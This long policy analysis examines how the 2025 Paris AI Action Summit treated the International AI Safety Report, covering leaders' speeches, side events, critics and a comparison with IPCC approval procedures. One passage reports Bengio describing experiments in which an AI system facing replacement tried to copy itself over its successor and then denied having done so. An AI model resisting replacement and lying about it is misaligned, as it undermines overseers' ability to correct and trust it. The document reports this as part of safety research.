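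"Consensus" is also an odd word for the International AI Safety Report, because the experts still disagreed about loss of control and had left open where to set risk thresholds and how to measure capabilities. Standards for dangerous capabilities depend on answers to those questions. The organisers were proposing to move on to the second and third steps when the scientists had only partly finished the first.

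The organisers did plan to address severe risk. They wrote that the summit's results would deal with AI's impact on cyber security and with "identifying and controlling the serious risks" of malicious use. They also promised to take stock of the safety commitments that companies had already made. They did not mention loss of control. In his foreword to the kit, Macron mentioned only risks to the reliability of information and the protection of rights, and the risk of unequal access.

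The wording predates the report's publication. On 22 January, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' web page *AI Action Summit* (2025) gave the summit's aim as establishing "scientific foundations, solutions and standards", as if the science were still to be done in Paris. The Élysée repeated the wording in a background text of 7 February, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2025), without mentioning the report, which had been public for nine days. Press offices often reuse text, so the omission may have carried over from the earlier version.

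French officials often praised science, but they tended to mean research that a country funds and profits from rather than an assessment of evidence about danger. The research minister, Philippe Baptiste, spoke at the École Polytechnique on 7 February, the second of two science days that opened the summit week. In *Discours de Philippe Baptiste à l'occasion des Science Days* (Baptiste, 2025), he called AI above all "a research challenge". He said that AI agents raise "profound questions about security, system robustness, and trust" and that AI brings unprecedented risks in cyber security. The report covers both subjects. Most of the speech, however, was about AI's usefulness to other sciences and about French laboratories, computing power and the recruitment of talent. He did not mention the report, although his audience was largely researchers.

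### When Bouverot spoke of science fiction

The surviving transcripts and direct quotations of Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, are milder than Transformer's account of her "science fiction" remark. In her introduction to the press kit, Bouverot promised to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", by which she meant a week of showing what people could do with it. She used the phrase twice more before the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February, according to the committee's *Compte rendu n° 31* (Assemblée nationale, 2025). At the opening ceremony on 10 February, she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", meaning the world of AI applications. China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) carries that quotation, from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

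Two other speakers also referred to science fiction, in Paris or shortly before. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opened the summit with Bouverot, according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025). A few days earlier, Li had said that AI policy should rest on "science, not science fiction", as Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on ‘science’* reported. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the summit that AI had gone from "the stuff of science fiction" to a powerful force, in a speech published by the UN.

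| Speaker | Occasion | What the speaker meant |
|---|---|---|
| Bouverot | Press kit | The summit would show the public real uses of AI |
| Bouverot | National Assembly, 5 February (first use) | People who try AI find that it is a concrete tool with advantages and drawbacks |
| Bouverot | National Assembly, 5 February (second use) | The debate had moved on to concrete cases, such as schools |
| Li | Principles for AI policy, the week before the summit | Policymakers should deal with AI as it is, not with "utopia or apocalypse" |
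| Bouverot | Opening ceremony, 10 February | It was time to turn to applications |
| Guterres | Speech to the summit | AI was already powerful, and the world was not ready |

Bouverot was not discussing biological weapons, cyber attack or loss of control in any of these four uses. At the National Assembly she was arguing for training, which she thought would reduce people's fear of AI. Li came closer to dismissing extreme scenarios, and since the two women opened the same ceremony, a listener could easily have confused their remarks. But Transformer's account appeared before the ceremony, so such confusion cannot explain it, and Bouverot may have said something stronger elsewhere. Still, the quotations on record are weak evidence of her views on catastrophic risk. The organisers' plans and publications are better evidence that they chose to give it little attention.

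Her other remarks show her priorities more clearly. In July 2024, six months before the report came out, Axios summed up her message in the headline *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). On the eve of the summit she said, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks", as quoted in Nukta's *Experts call for regulation* (2025). The word "only" shows that she did not rule the subject out, but the dangers she raised herself were mostly environmental and social. Milmo (2025) reported in *‘Engine of inequality’* that she used her opening speech to describe AI's current trajectory as unsustainable because of the energy and resources it requires.

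At the National Assembly hearing, a week after the report's publication, Bouverot presented the summit's aims and two main initiatives, the foundation and the coalition for sustainable AI, without mentioning the report. Jobs were central to the French agenda, and when a deputy asked on what basis she was reassuring people about them, she cited research by the economist Philippe Aghion. He had used official statistics to show productivity gains in firms that invested early in AI.

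At the same hearing, Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said that AI at the international level was first of all a contest of narratives. He divided the debate into "techno-optimists" and "alarmists" who emphasise potentially existential risks. This division left little room for the approach the report had just offered, which was to discuss each of those risks according to the state of the evidence for it.

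### The leaders' speeches

Macron closed the first day of the summit with a speech to ministers, entrepreneurs and investors (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He announced €109 billion of investment and offered France's nuclear electricity to data centres with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". He promised to protect children, copyright and human creativity, and to approve data centres at the speed France had shown in rebuilding Notre-Dame cathedral. He summed up his approach as "Let's rush". He did not mention the report or any severe risk, and never used the word "risk".

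The audience partly explains this, since investors seldom attend a speech to hear about risks such as biological weapons, and Macron told them he would return to "smart regulation" and the public interest with heads of state and government the next day. But his enthusiasm for speed is hard to reconcile with the report's warning about how competition affects safety.

Narendra Modi said more about risk in his opening address on 11 February, published by PMIndia, the Indian prime minister's website. He said that AI was developing at "unprecedented scale and speed" and that countries needed common governance and standards to "address risks, and build trust". He named bias, cyber security, disinformation, deepfakes, job losses and energy use. He said that an AI app asked to draw someone writing with their left hand would probably show them using their right, as an example of how training data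 can skew a system.

Modi came closest to discussing loss of control in the final lines of his speech. He said that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that nobody except humans "holds the key to our collective future". The International AI Safety Report had ended with a similar point, that the outcome depends on people's choices, but presented it as a reason for policymakers to act on the risks. Modi, who did not mention the report, offered it mainly as reassurance.

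In *PM Modi's Closing Remarks at AI Action Summit*, Modi (2025) found "unity in vision and unity in purpose" among those present, on the same day that Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement. The official account by the Embassy of India, Paris, *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), lists "safe and trusted governance of AI" last among five themes.

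Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, brought a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Chappaz told the deputies in March that €50 billion of this would be public money, including €20 billion for giant computing centres to train large models. Chappaz and Macron both treated the plan as a matter of European investment and competitiveness, and neither connected it with the evidence on risk.

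The US vice-president, JD Vance, was the bluntest. *AI Action Summit in Paris highlights a shifting policy landscape*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, quotes him telling the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He had come to talk about opportunity instead. He also distrusted safety arguments from large established companies, and said that when one asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade and development, quoted this with approval.

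Vance questioned the motives of people who ask for rules. It is sensible to question a company's motives, but the objection has less force against a report that governments commissioned and whose experts could not propose regulation. In making this argument, Vance did not address the evidence on biology and cyber attacks.

### The hosts' case and the objections to it

The French hosts had a serious case for a broader summit. In the press kit, they pointed out that only seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. People in those 119 countries would live with the effects of AI without any say in it. More than 700 participants worked in the preparatory groups, and the organisers consulted hundreds of companies and civil society organisations. Three days after the summit, Bouverot (2025) argued in *Bending AI development towards shared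 progress* that people had to master AI and direct it towards shared progress by reconciling innovation with sovereignty and with social and environmental responsibility.

eTrade for all went further and praised the summit for turning from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, innovation and the public good. Critics replied that safety had become an afterthought at a particularly bad moment. Stanford HAI noted that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were warning that radically transformative AI was close. The criticism is notable for its origin, since Li is a co-director of that institute. Its writers shared her view that worries about AI consciousness and free will belonged to science fiction, but they did not extend this to safety in general. A wide agenda also doesn't require anyone to ignore the report, which covers many of the same subjects.

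The hosts also wanted practical tools. The *AI Action Summit report* by AI for Good, a programme of the UN's telecommunications agency, called Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". Africanews' *Paris AI summit experts adress threats and safety* (2025) reports that Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, promoted software to combat hate speech and child sexual abuse at the Grand Palais and called for a shared store of such software and data. The organisers planned a half-day exercise in which 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists would rehearse cyber crises involving AI systems.

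Some of these tools could do a lot of good. But the report contains no rules for them to replace, and it discusses technical methods for reducing harm at length. The software that Surman described addressed harms that Bengio and colleagues considered well established. The cyber exercise came closer to one of the emerging risks, but neither addressed biological attack or loss of control.

The third part of the case was that people must trust AI before they will use it widely, and that this trust depends on safety. Chappaz argued this on publication day, and the organisers wrote in the press kit that safety and security "are central to trust". This is a shrewd argument to make to governments that mainly want growth, but people can also trust unsafe systems. The report describes one route to loss of control that begins when people stop checking systems because they seem trustworthy. Governments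 that judge safety by public confidence will not notice that problem.

In an official account of the preparatory work, Singh and Verdier, who chaired the working group on governance, concluded that AI needed a collective response, partly to stop a "frenetic race" from becoming a "race to the bottom" in which countries lose sight of safety. This warning is stronger than anything in the Paris statement. They listed "robustness, security and safety" among five established principles of governance, but did not discuss particular dangers or mention the International AI Safety Report. They said the group's talks on making standards and policies compatible were inconclusive.

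The group also reviewed existing international AI initiatives, and this review may mention the report. The group's rapporteurs chose not to publish the review because it relied on the initiatives' own descriptions, which they had neither the capacity nor the authority to check. They made it available to the group's members, the international organisations concerned and the people facilitating work on the Global Digital Compact. In public, the group contributed a list of needs and principles but no assessment of the evidence.

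The second account is from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia sat on the summit's steering committee and took part in the Trust in AI track, which the department described as "focused on improving institutional efforts" begun at Bletchley and Seoul. It named three such efforts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the safety commitments made by companies, and the report, which it called by the title of the interim version. The report therefore had a place in the official preparations, though the Paris statement and the press kit don't show this.

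The department described "institutional" work on continuing and improving the report, but no discussion of its findings. Chappaz had likewise said on publication day that the work should continue. French officials and their partners treated the report as a useful institution to maintain, rather than treating its conclusions as a reason to act in Paris.

### France's later position and the 2026 Paris Call

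France kept its emphasis on industry for most of 2025. At a conference on AI adoption in Paris that November, Macron told Europeans to "stop being naïve" and support their own AI companies, Science|Business reported. His emphasis had changed by the following summer. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June 2026, he urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WGAU (2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a similar appeal there for an international forum on AI guardrails.

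On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. They agreed to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration far closer to the report's concerns than the 2025 statement was. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, focused particularly on misuse in cyber attacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The declaration covers all three catastrophic risks that the 2025 statement left out.

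The declaration still does not refer to either edition of the International AI Safety Report. The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists earlier work that laid the ground for cooperation, including the company commitments made in Seoul, the G7's Hiroshima process and Evian meeting, and a UN Security Council meeting in September. The list also omits the Bletchley summit and, more surprisingly, France's own summit of 2025.

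Bengio was nevertheless involved through his research organisation, LawZero, which is among the civil society signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments signed on the first day, and a Dutch list from the next day has nine, including Britain, which had refused to sign the 2025 statement. India, the co-chair in 2025, is not on either list. Neither are the United States and China, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

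Macron justified the new urgency by what had happened since governments met in Paris in 2025. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces a message in which he wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that people had already seen it bring "real risks to our collective security". He did not cite a scientific assessment. The governments in Paris had been able to read a forecast of such risks, but had mostly talked about other things.

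The commitments overlap with several questions Bengio's group had left open. The signatories agreed to make test results comparable, publish those that are not sensitive, and share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models they control, including during training. There was still no agreement on the thresholds promised in Seoul. Stanciuc reported that the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

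## Where the report was presented in Paris and what attendees said

On 31 January 2025, two days after the report came out, Bello (2025), head of summits at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, included it in a list of what to expect at the Paris summit. Bengio presented or discussed the report in the city at least three times between 6 and 11 February. None of these three events was in the Grand Palais, where the summit met, and the only one that serving ministers are known to have attended had a private host.

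| Date | Host and place | Audience | Ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | École normale supérieure, a leading French university | Scientists and at least one news agency | None mentioned |
| 9 February (10 February in some accounts) | Tony Blair Institute, at a private club | Invited politicians, researchers and executives | Several, from different countries |
| 11 February, 5:45 pm | Renaissance Numérique, Microsoft and Impact AI, with a law firm | By invitation | A former French prime minister, but no serving minister on the programme |

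### The talk at the École normale supérieure

Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure on Thursday 6 February, as scientists gathered for the start of the summit week. AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) led with his warning that the race between technology companies could have harmful effects. He spoke about the already familiar problem of fake and misleading content and the growing evidence on biological and cyber attacks. He feared a longer-term loss of control over systems that might be motivated by "their own will to survive", according to the version in Free Malaysia Today (2025). He also said that DeepSeek's new model had "sped up the race".

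The summary of the evidence on attacks closely matches the report. The phrase about a will to survive is Bengio's own and goes further than the report, which was cautious about the argument that AI would resist being switched off.

The official science conference opened the same day at a different institution, the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, according to the programme published by the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who had contributed to the report, attended it. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) recalled hearing Bengio present the report but did not say where. He may have meant the talk at the École normale supérieure, or there may have been a fourth presentation, possibly within the official programme.

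Bengio told the audience that his biggest concern was the pace of change, which had been significant even since the experts finished writing in late 2024. The discussion afterwards covered AI agency, cyber security and the concentration of power in a few organisations. McDermid reported that attendees generally agreed on views the report's mandate would not have allowed the experts to include. They thought that reducing the risks would take policy as well as science and engineering, and that effective regulation can help innovation.

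### Bengio and Fu Ying

The gathering with the most politicians was a forum called "Governing in the Age of AI". The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, held it at the Cercle de l'Union Interalliée, a private club. Matteo Renzi, a former Italian prime minister who advises the institute, gave opening remarks. Anne Bouverot also gave opening remarks, according to *AI Action Summit: Day 3*, an update from the British technology trade association techUK (2025).

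McDermid, who was there, doubted that he had ever been among so many current and former ministers from so many countries. They included Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, and Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Teo was on the panel that discussed the second report in New Delhi a year later. None of the accounts of the Paris forum identifies which ministers attended the session with Bengio, so it is unclear whether Kyle or Teo heard him.

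That session, "Advancing the Science of AI Safety", featured Bengio with Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on AI policy, and Fu Ying. Fu, formerly China's vice-minister of foreign affairs and its ambassador in London, was by then an academic at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so her remarks were not a formal Chinese position.

Sources disagree about the date of the session. *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), published by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at her university, and Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* both give Monday 10 February. But BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* places the session before the summit opened, and techUK described the forum in an update that said the summit would open "tomorrow". Sunday 9 February is therefore more likely. Beijing is seven hours ahead of Paris, so a Sunday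 evening event would have ended on Monday by Chinese time, which may explain the discrepancy.

The two main accounts of what Fu said about the report differ sharply. In the BBC's account, she joked about its length, thanking Bengio for a "very, very long" document, saying that the Chinese translation came to around 400 pages, and admitting that she had not finished it. In the Tsinghua account, which does not include the joke, she said that the report had "received much attention in China" and that one of its closing statements was particularly thought-provoking: that the decisions of societies and governments would determine which path AI takes. She repeated the compliment eleven days later in an article about the panel, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025).

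She probably said both things. A broadcaster would naturally quote the teasing, and a university would quote the praise. The statement she picked out suited her argument that governments, especially those of China and the United States, had to cooperate, though it is not one of the findings on danger.

Fu's argument came closer to the subject of loss of control than Modi's or Macron's speeches did. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that if they used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". She thought few people saw much hope of such cooperation, and blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress.

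Fu, a former senior official, and Bengio disagreed openly about open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and adapt. Fu argued that openness helps people find and fix faults, and that the big companies' secrecy makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology, though he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. This debate about how to manage risk took place outside the summit.

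### The last evening

Bengio's other presentation was at a round table on what AI developers could learn from industries such as aviation and nuclear energy. Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank on digital policy, organised it with Microsoft and the association Impact AI. Renaissance Numérique's programme, *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, gave Bengio ten minutes, right after opening remarks by Bernard Cazeneuve, a former French prime minister. The event began at 5:30 pm on the second and last day of the summit. The discussion could not have influenced the Paris statement, which had contained the same safety paragraph since January.

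*Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (Van de Blankevoort, 2025) summarised the discussion for the organisers. Bengio reminded the audience that the report made no recommendations, and explained why scientists disagreed about the risks.

Bengio then described recent experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it. The system tried to copy itself over the new version and, when asked, denied having done anything. Bengio found the result "interesting, but not really funny", because people might not be able to catch more capable systems doing the same.

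He also said that companies were investing too little in safety research because they were focused on competition, and that they lacked incentives to change, such as liability or legal threats. He had just told listeners that the report contained no policy advice, but they could easily have mistaken this advice of his own for one of its conclusions.

The panel that followed is the best evidence that officials and companies engaged with the report in Paris. Its four members came from Microsoft, the OECD, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and Partnership on AI, a non-profit. All four said the most pressing problem was the lack of a global scientific consensus on what the risks are and how to evaluate and reduce them. They had just heard about a report by 96 experts, and they treated it as a beginning. Denise Wong, from Singapore, called it "a first step in this direction". The OECD expected to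 contribute to future versions.

Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said testing was difficult in practice. For genome editing, she said, the European Union had set general testing rules while the United States decided case by case. She said she could count the established independent AI testing companies on one hand, or perhaps two. Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI wanted international scientific institutions with clear procedures for reaching consensus. These were useful responses to the measurement questions Bengio's group had left open. According to the summary, the panel did not go into biological weapons or cyber attacks.

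### Inside the Grand Palais

Published accounts of the two days in the Grand Palais do not mention a presentation of the report. techUK's daily update for 10 February describes Bouverot's opening speech, Fei-Fei Li's keynote and a panel on data for scientific research. McDermid, who had worked on the report and spoke in the building, does not mention a presentation either.

This is suggestive but not proof, because the summit had many sessions and each account covers only a few. It also included meetings that most attendees could not enter. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, described two separate events, one for government leaders and one for everybody else. His slides, *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, list Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all of whom worked on the report, among the experts at the leaders' event. Any of them could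 have raised the findings with a head of government, and the public record would not show it.

AI safety did have a place on the public programme. McDermid, who contributed to the report, joined a panel at the Grand Palais on trust, governance and industry commitments. Audrey Plonk of the OECD moderated, and the other panellists were Takuo Imagawa, a Japanese vice-minister; Lisa Soder, a researcher at the think tank interface; and executives from the AI companies Cohere and AMD Silo AI. According to interface, they discussed progress on the commitments companies had made in Seoul on the safety of the most advanced AI, and on a similar G7 process. McDermid wrote that they reached no firm conclusions.

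### How far the critics' accounts hold up

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris that week, made the best-known complaint in an article for RUSI. He wrote that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk, that discussion of the report was relegated to "a back room", and that organisations had hurriedly arranged their own presentations in hotels around the city. Since Bletchley, he had wanted the summits to keep up their momentum on safety and move towards binding commitments.

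In an earlier post, reproduced in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* on the blog thezvi, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the report was discussed in "a little hotel room offsite", so the "back room" was probably not in the Grand Palais. Neither description fits the Blair Institute's forum, with its ministers and formal dinner, but both may fit another event he attended. "Excised" is too strong, given the panel on company commitments. The record supports his broader point that the known discussions of the report took place away from the summit itself.

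Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster, made a similar complaint in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, writing that the summit had turned the report into "one of many side events and ignored it completely". He does not say that he was there. He wanted governments to tell companies how dangerous a model must be before it needs safeguards, and to press them for better commitments. He wrote that the summit had done nothing about commitments, which overlooks the Grand Palais panel, even if the panel achieved little. But he welcomed French investment in AI and agreed with much of Vance's speech.

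Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, said the summit had "sidelined" the report's scientists while banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". They were more positive about the side events, where they saw evidence of a year's progress in research on managing AI risk.

There were many such events. An OECD list includes AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only gathering held on 9 February from 1:30 to 10:30 pm, with panels on international cooperation and on safety at the leading AI companies. If the Blair Institute's forum was on the same day, people interested in AI safety may have had to choose between them.

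Knott attended a workshop on national AI safety institutes that included speakers from the United States and France. Speakers there, whom he did not name, called the summit "a wasted opportunity" and said that people should have heard more about the report. If they included staff of the American or French institutes, the complaint came from inside governments as well as from campaigners. Knott agreed and proposed that safety reports should be a central focus of future summits. In a second set of slides, *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, he noted that the report was supposed to inform the discussion in Paris and added, "that didn't happen!"

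Most of these witnesses wanted the same thing from the summit, and some had read or quoted one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses would be. Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University, is a more useful check because he wanted the opposite. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) welcomed the summit as a chance to marginalise "so-called existential risks" permanently. He saw the same change as the safety campaigners and disagreed with them only about whether it was good.

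Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University also disliked the summit, but remembered it differently. They thought its underlying message was deregulation, and that companies were promoting "AI safety" for their own benefit. In *The Paris AI Summit* (2025), they reported that panels made "continued references to existential risks". Someone tired of hearing about such risks would notice these references more than a safety researcher who hoped for more of them, but the account is still a reason to doubt that the subject had disappeared altogether.

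### More favourable accounts

The trade association techUK gave the report a much bigger role. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists the report's publication first among four main developments, ahead of the public-interest AI foundation, the coalition on sustainability and the Paris statement.

However, the list does not show that governments used the report. The document was already public when the summit opened, so it was an outcome only in the sense that the summit had been its deadline. The order of the list may not mean much either, because techUK introduced the four items under the headings of safety, investment, sustainability and international cooperation, and the report was the only item about safety. The article describes who wrote the report and what it covers, but does not mention anyone discussing it at the summit.

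In its summit report, AI for Good found the document out of step with a "more pragmatic" approach to security. It also repeated Fu's joke, reporting that the former ambassador had suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read"). That passage omits her more serious comments. The complaint about length was fair, since the document ran to nearly 300 pages, but the experts had provided an executive summary.

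Finlay, who was on the panel after Bengio's talk on 11 February, was more optimistic than the safety campaigners. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025), she said that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here", and she was confident of this even if the official actions brought no tangible progress. Those conversations would include the ones at side events such as her own panel.

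OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders were more interested in getting large data centres built in their countries than in discussing safety. OpenAI had a commercial interest in those data centres and in being seen as a welcome partner, so its executives were not neutral sources. But this is one of the few accounts from people who were in such meetings, and it is consistent with what the leaders said in public.

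### Bengio's own verdict

In a post on X, which thezvi reproduces, Bengio first acknowledged that there had been important discussions, particularly about innovation in health and the environment. But he thought these promises would come true only if people dealt realistically with the risks from the rapid development of the most advanced models. He wrote that science showed AI posed major risks, soon enough that leaders needed to take them "much more seriously". He concluded: "The Summit missed this opportunity."

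As chair of the report, he was well placed to judge whether governments had taken up its findings, though he was hardly impartial. The claim about timing is also firmer than anything in the report, whose writers disagreed on that point. His complaint is stronger if it is about the leaders' lack of attention, because the experts had said that the possibility of rapid progress was serious enough to study urgently, and the leaders had said almost nothing about it.

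Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to focus on AI risk, economic change and keeping democracies ahead. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described the discussions as "really useful". The experts had assessed both companies' models.

### What reached the public

Newspapers reported the findings on catastrophic risk before the summit rather than during it. AFP's story from the École normale supérieure appeared as far away as Malaysia and Kenya on 7 February, three days before the opening. Readers learned that an international report existed, that evidence on biological and cyber attacks was growing, and that the report's chair, Bengio, feared a loss of control. The story quoted Bengio on the last point but did not mention that his co-authors disagreed about it.

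The BBC's article about the panel with Fu probably gave the report some of its widest publicity. The article mentioned how many experts had written the report, how long the Chinese version was and that a former ambassador had made fun of it, but it included none of the findings.

Once the leaders arrived, journalists turned to other news. MacCarthy observed that most coverage was about the supposed triumph of innovation over regulation. Axios led with the optimism in the Grand Palais and quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who said that "the biggest risk could be missing out". A column in the Taipei Times (2025) complained that "you had to squint to find anything safety related" in the platitudes. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticised the lack of any conversation about what kind of world people would want with human-level AI.

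News coverage of the summit mentioned safety, but mainly because critics said it was missing. Axios put Bengio's verdict near the end of its article and called him a "professor and AI pioneer", without saying that he had just led a report on AI safety for some thirty governments.

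## How the report's design compares with climate assessments

No rule obliged the leaders in Paris to respond to the International AI Safety Report, so the hosts could leave its findings to the side events. Governments follow stricter rules for climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body with 195 member countries, asks scientists to assess published research, and its member governments then approve the main conclusions line by line. The UK government based much of the AI report's design on the IPCC, but did not include a step for governments to approve the conclusions.

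### What Britain borrowed

For both the AI report and climate assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), experts review existing research, set out serious disagreements and refrain from recommending policies. The IPCC's procedures (2018) define the summary for policymakers, a short text that accompanies each report, as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The AI report's lack of recommendations cannot explain much of its weak effect in Paris, because climate reports have shaped negotiations under the same restriction. The two systems differ mainly in the role governments play.

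| Step | IPCC | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to write a report | Member governments, after a scoping meeting | Some thirty governments agreed at Bletchley to support one |
| Scope and outline | Member governments | The chair |
| Choice of authors | Elected scientific bureaus, largely from lists supplied by governments and observer organisations | The chair |
| Government comments | One combined set from each government, over at least eight weeks | Nominees comment at two or more meetings and see a near-final version |
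| Final wording of the summary | Governments and authors together, line by line | The chair |
| Remaining objections | Footnote or minutes | Footnote or appendix |
| Body that takes up the findings | The UN climate conference and its scientific committee | The next summit, with no set procedure |

Governments start shaping a climate report long before they approve it. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on direct observation of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, describes governments arguing over single terms in the outline. Oil-producing countries, for example, have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel". This can be tiresome for the scientists, but a government that has fought over the outline has a stake in the result. The rule about combined comments probably has a similar effect at home, since ministries must settle a national position before they reply. The British rules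 did not require anything like this of the nominees on Bengio's panel.

Accounts differ on who made the British rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that the UK government had set them unilaterally. According to the government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair and the Expert Advisory Panel agreed them. These accounts could both be true if Britain wrote the rules and the panel accepted them afterwards. Either way, the panel's consent did not commit any government.

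### How governments approve a climate summary

The IPCC has three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2024). Governments "accept" the long scientific chapters as a whole, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive and balanced but have not discussed every line. They "adopt" a synthesis report section by section. They "approve" only the summaries for policymakers, which requires delegates and authors to agree on each line.

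An approval session usually takes a week. The authors sit on a podium while delegates ask for changes to the sentence under discussion, and the authors judge whether each change fits the evidence in the chapters. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors informally at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are unhappy, one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country chair a separate meeting, which can last days. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If the talks fail, governments can delete the sentence or record the disagreement. They usually record it in the minutes because few want to be named in the summary.

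The authors also have some power in these sessions. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative".

A government that has agreed to a sentence in this way cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved its latest report and "therefore have full ownership of its contents". Mach, Freeman and colleagues likewise concluded in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016) that approval builds "joint ownership" between scientists and governments. This ownership has no legal force, but negotiators generally expect that a country will not reopen an approved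 finding in other talks.

The *International AI Safety Report* had no such session. The closest thing it has to a government endorsement is a joint foreword by Clara Chappaz and Peter Kyle, the French and British ministers. They called the work a "landmark report" that "lays the foundation for important discussions" at the Paris summit, but they did not endorse any specific finding. No other government signed the foreword.

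The AI report would be closest to what the IPCC classifies as a technical paper, a lesser kind of publication. Governments comment on a technical paper but do not approve it, the IPCC's bureau acts as its editorial board, and footnotes can record views that the text does not reflect. The paper carries a notice at the front that the panel has not considered it for formal acceptance or approval.

### From a climate finding to a conference decision

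The IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming shows how a finding can become part of an international agreement. The 2015 UN climate conference requested the report in the decision that adopted the Paris Agreement. The IPCC accepted the request in April 2016 (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018, *Global Warming of 1.5 ºC*). Governments approved the summary in 2018, and the IPCC released it that October.

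According to C1, one of the approved findings in the IPCC's *SR15 headline statements* (2018), global net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach zero around 2050 in model pathways that keep warming within 1.5°C or overshoot that limit only slightly.

Two months later, the special report was on the agenda of a standing scientific committee at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018) records that small island states, the least developed countries, the EU and many others wanted the committee to "welcome" the report. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused, and the United States said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not imply American endorsement. American officials had already recorded a similar reservation in the minutes of the approval session. Someone suggested welcoming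 "the effort of the IPCC experts", but many delegations thought this was too little, and the committee postponed the matter to its next session.

The conference's final text only welcomed the report's "timely completion", and negotiators removed language summarising the findings, according to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice*. Governments included the number in a conference decision three years later, when they recognised in the Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021 that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around the middle of the century.

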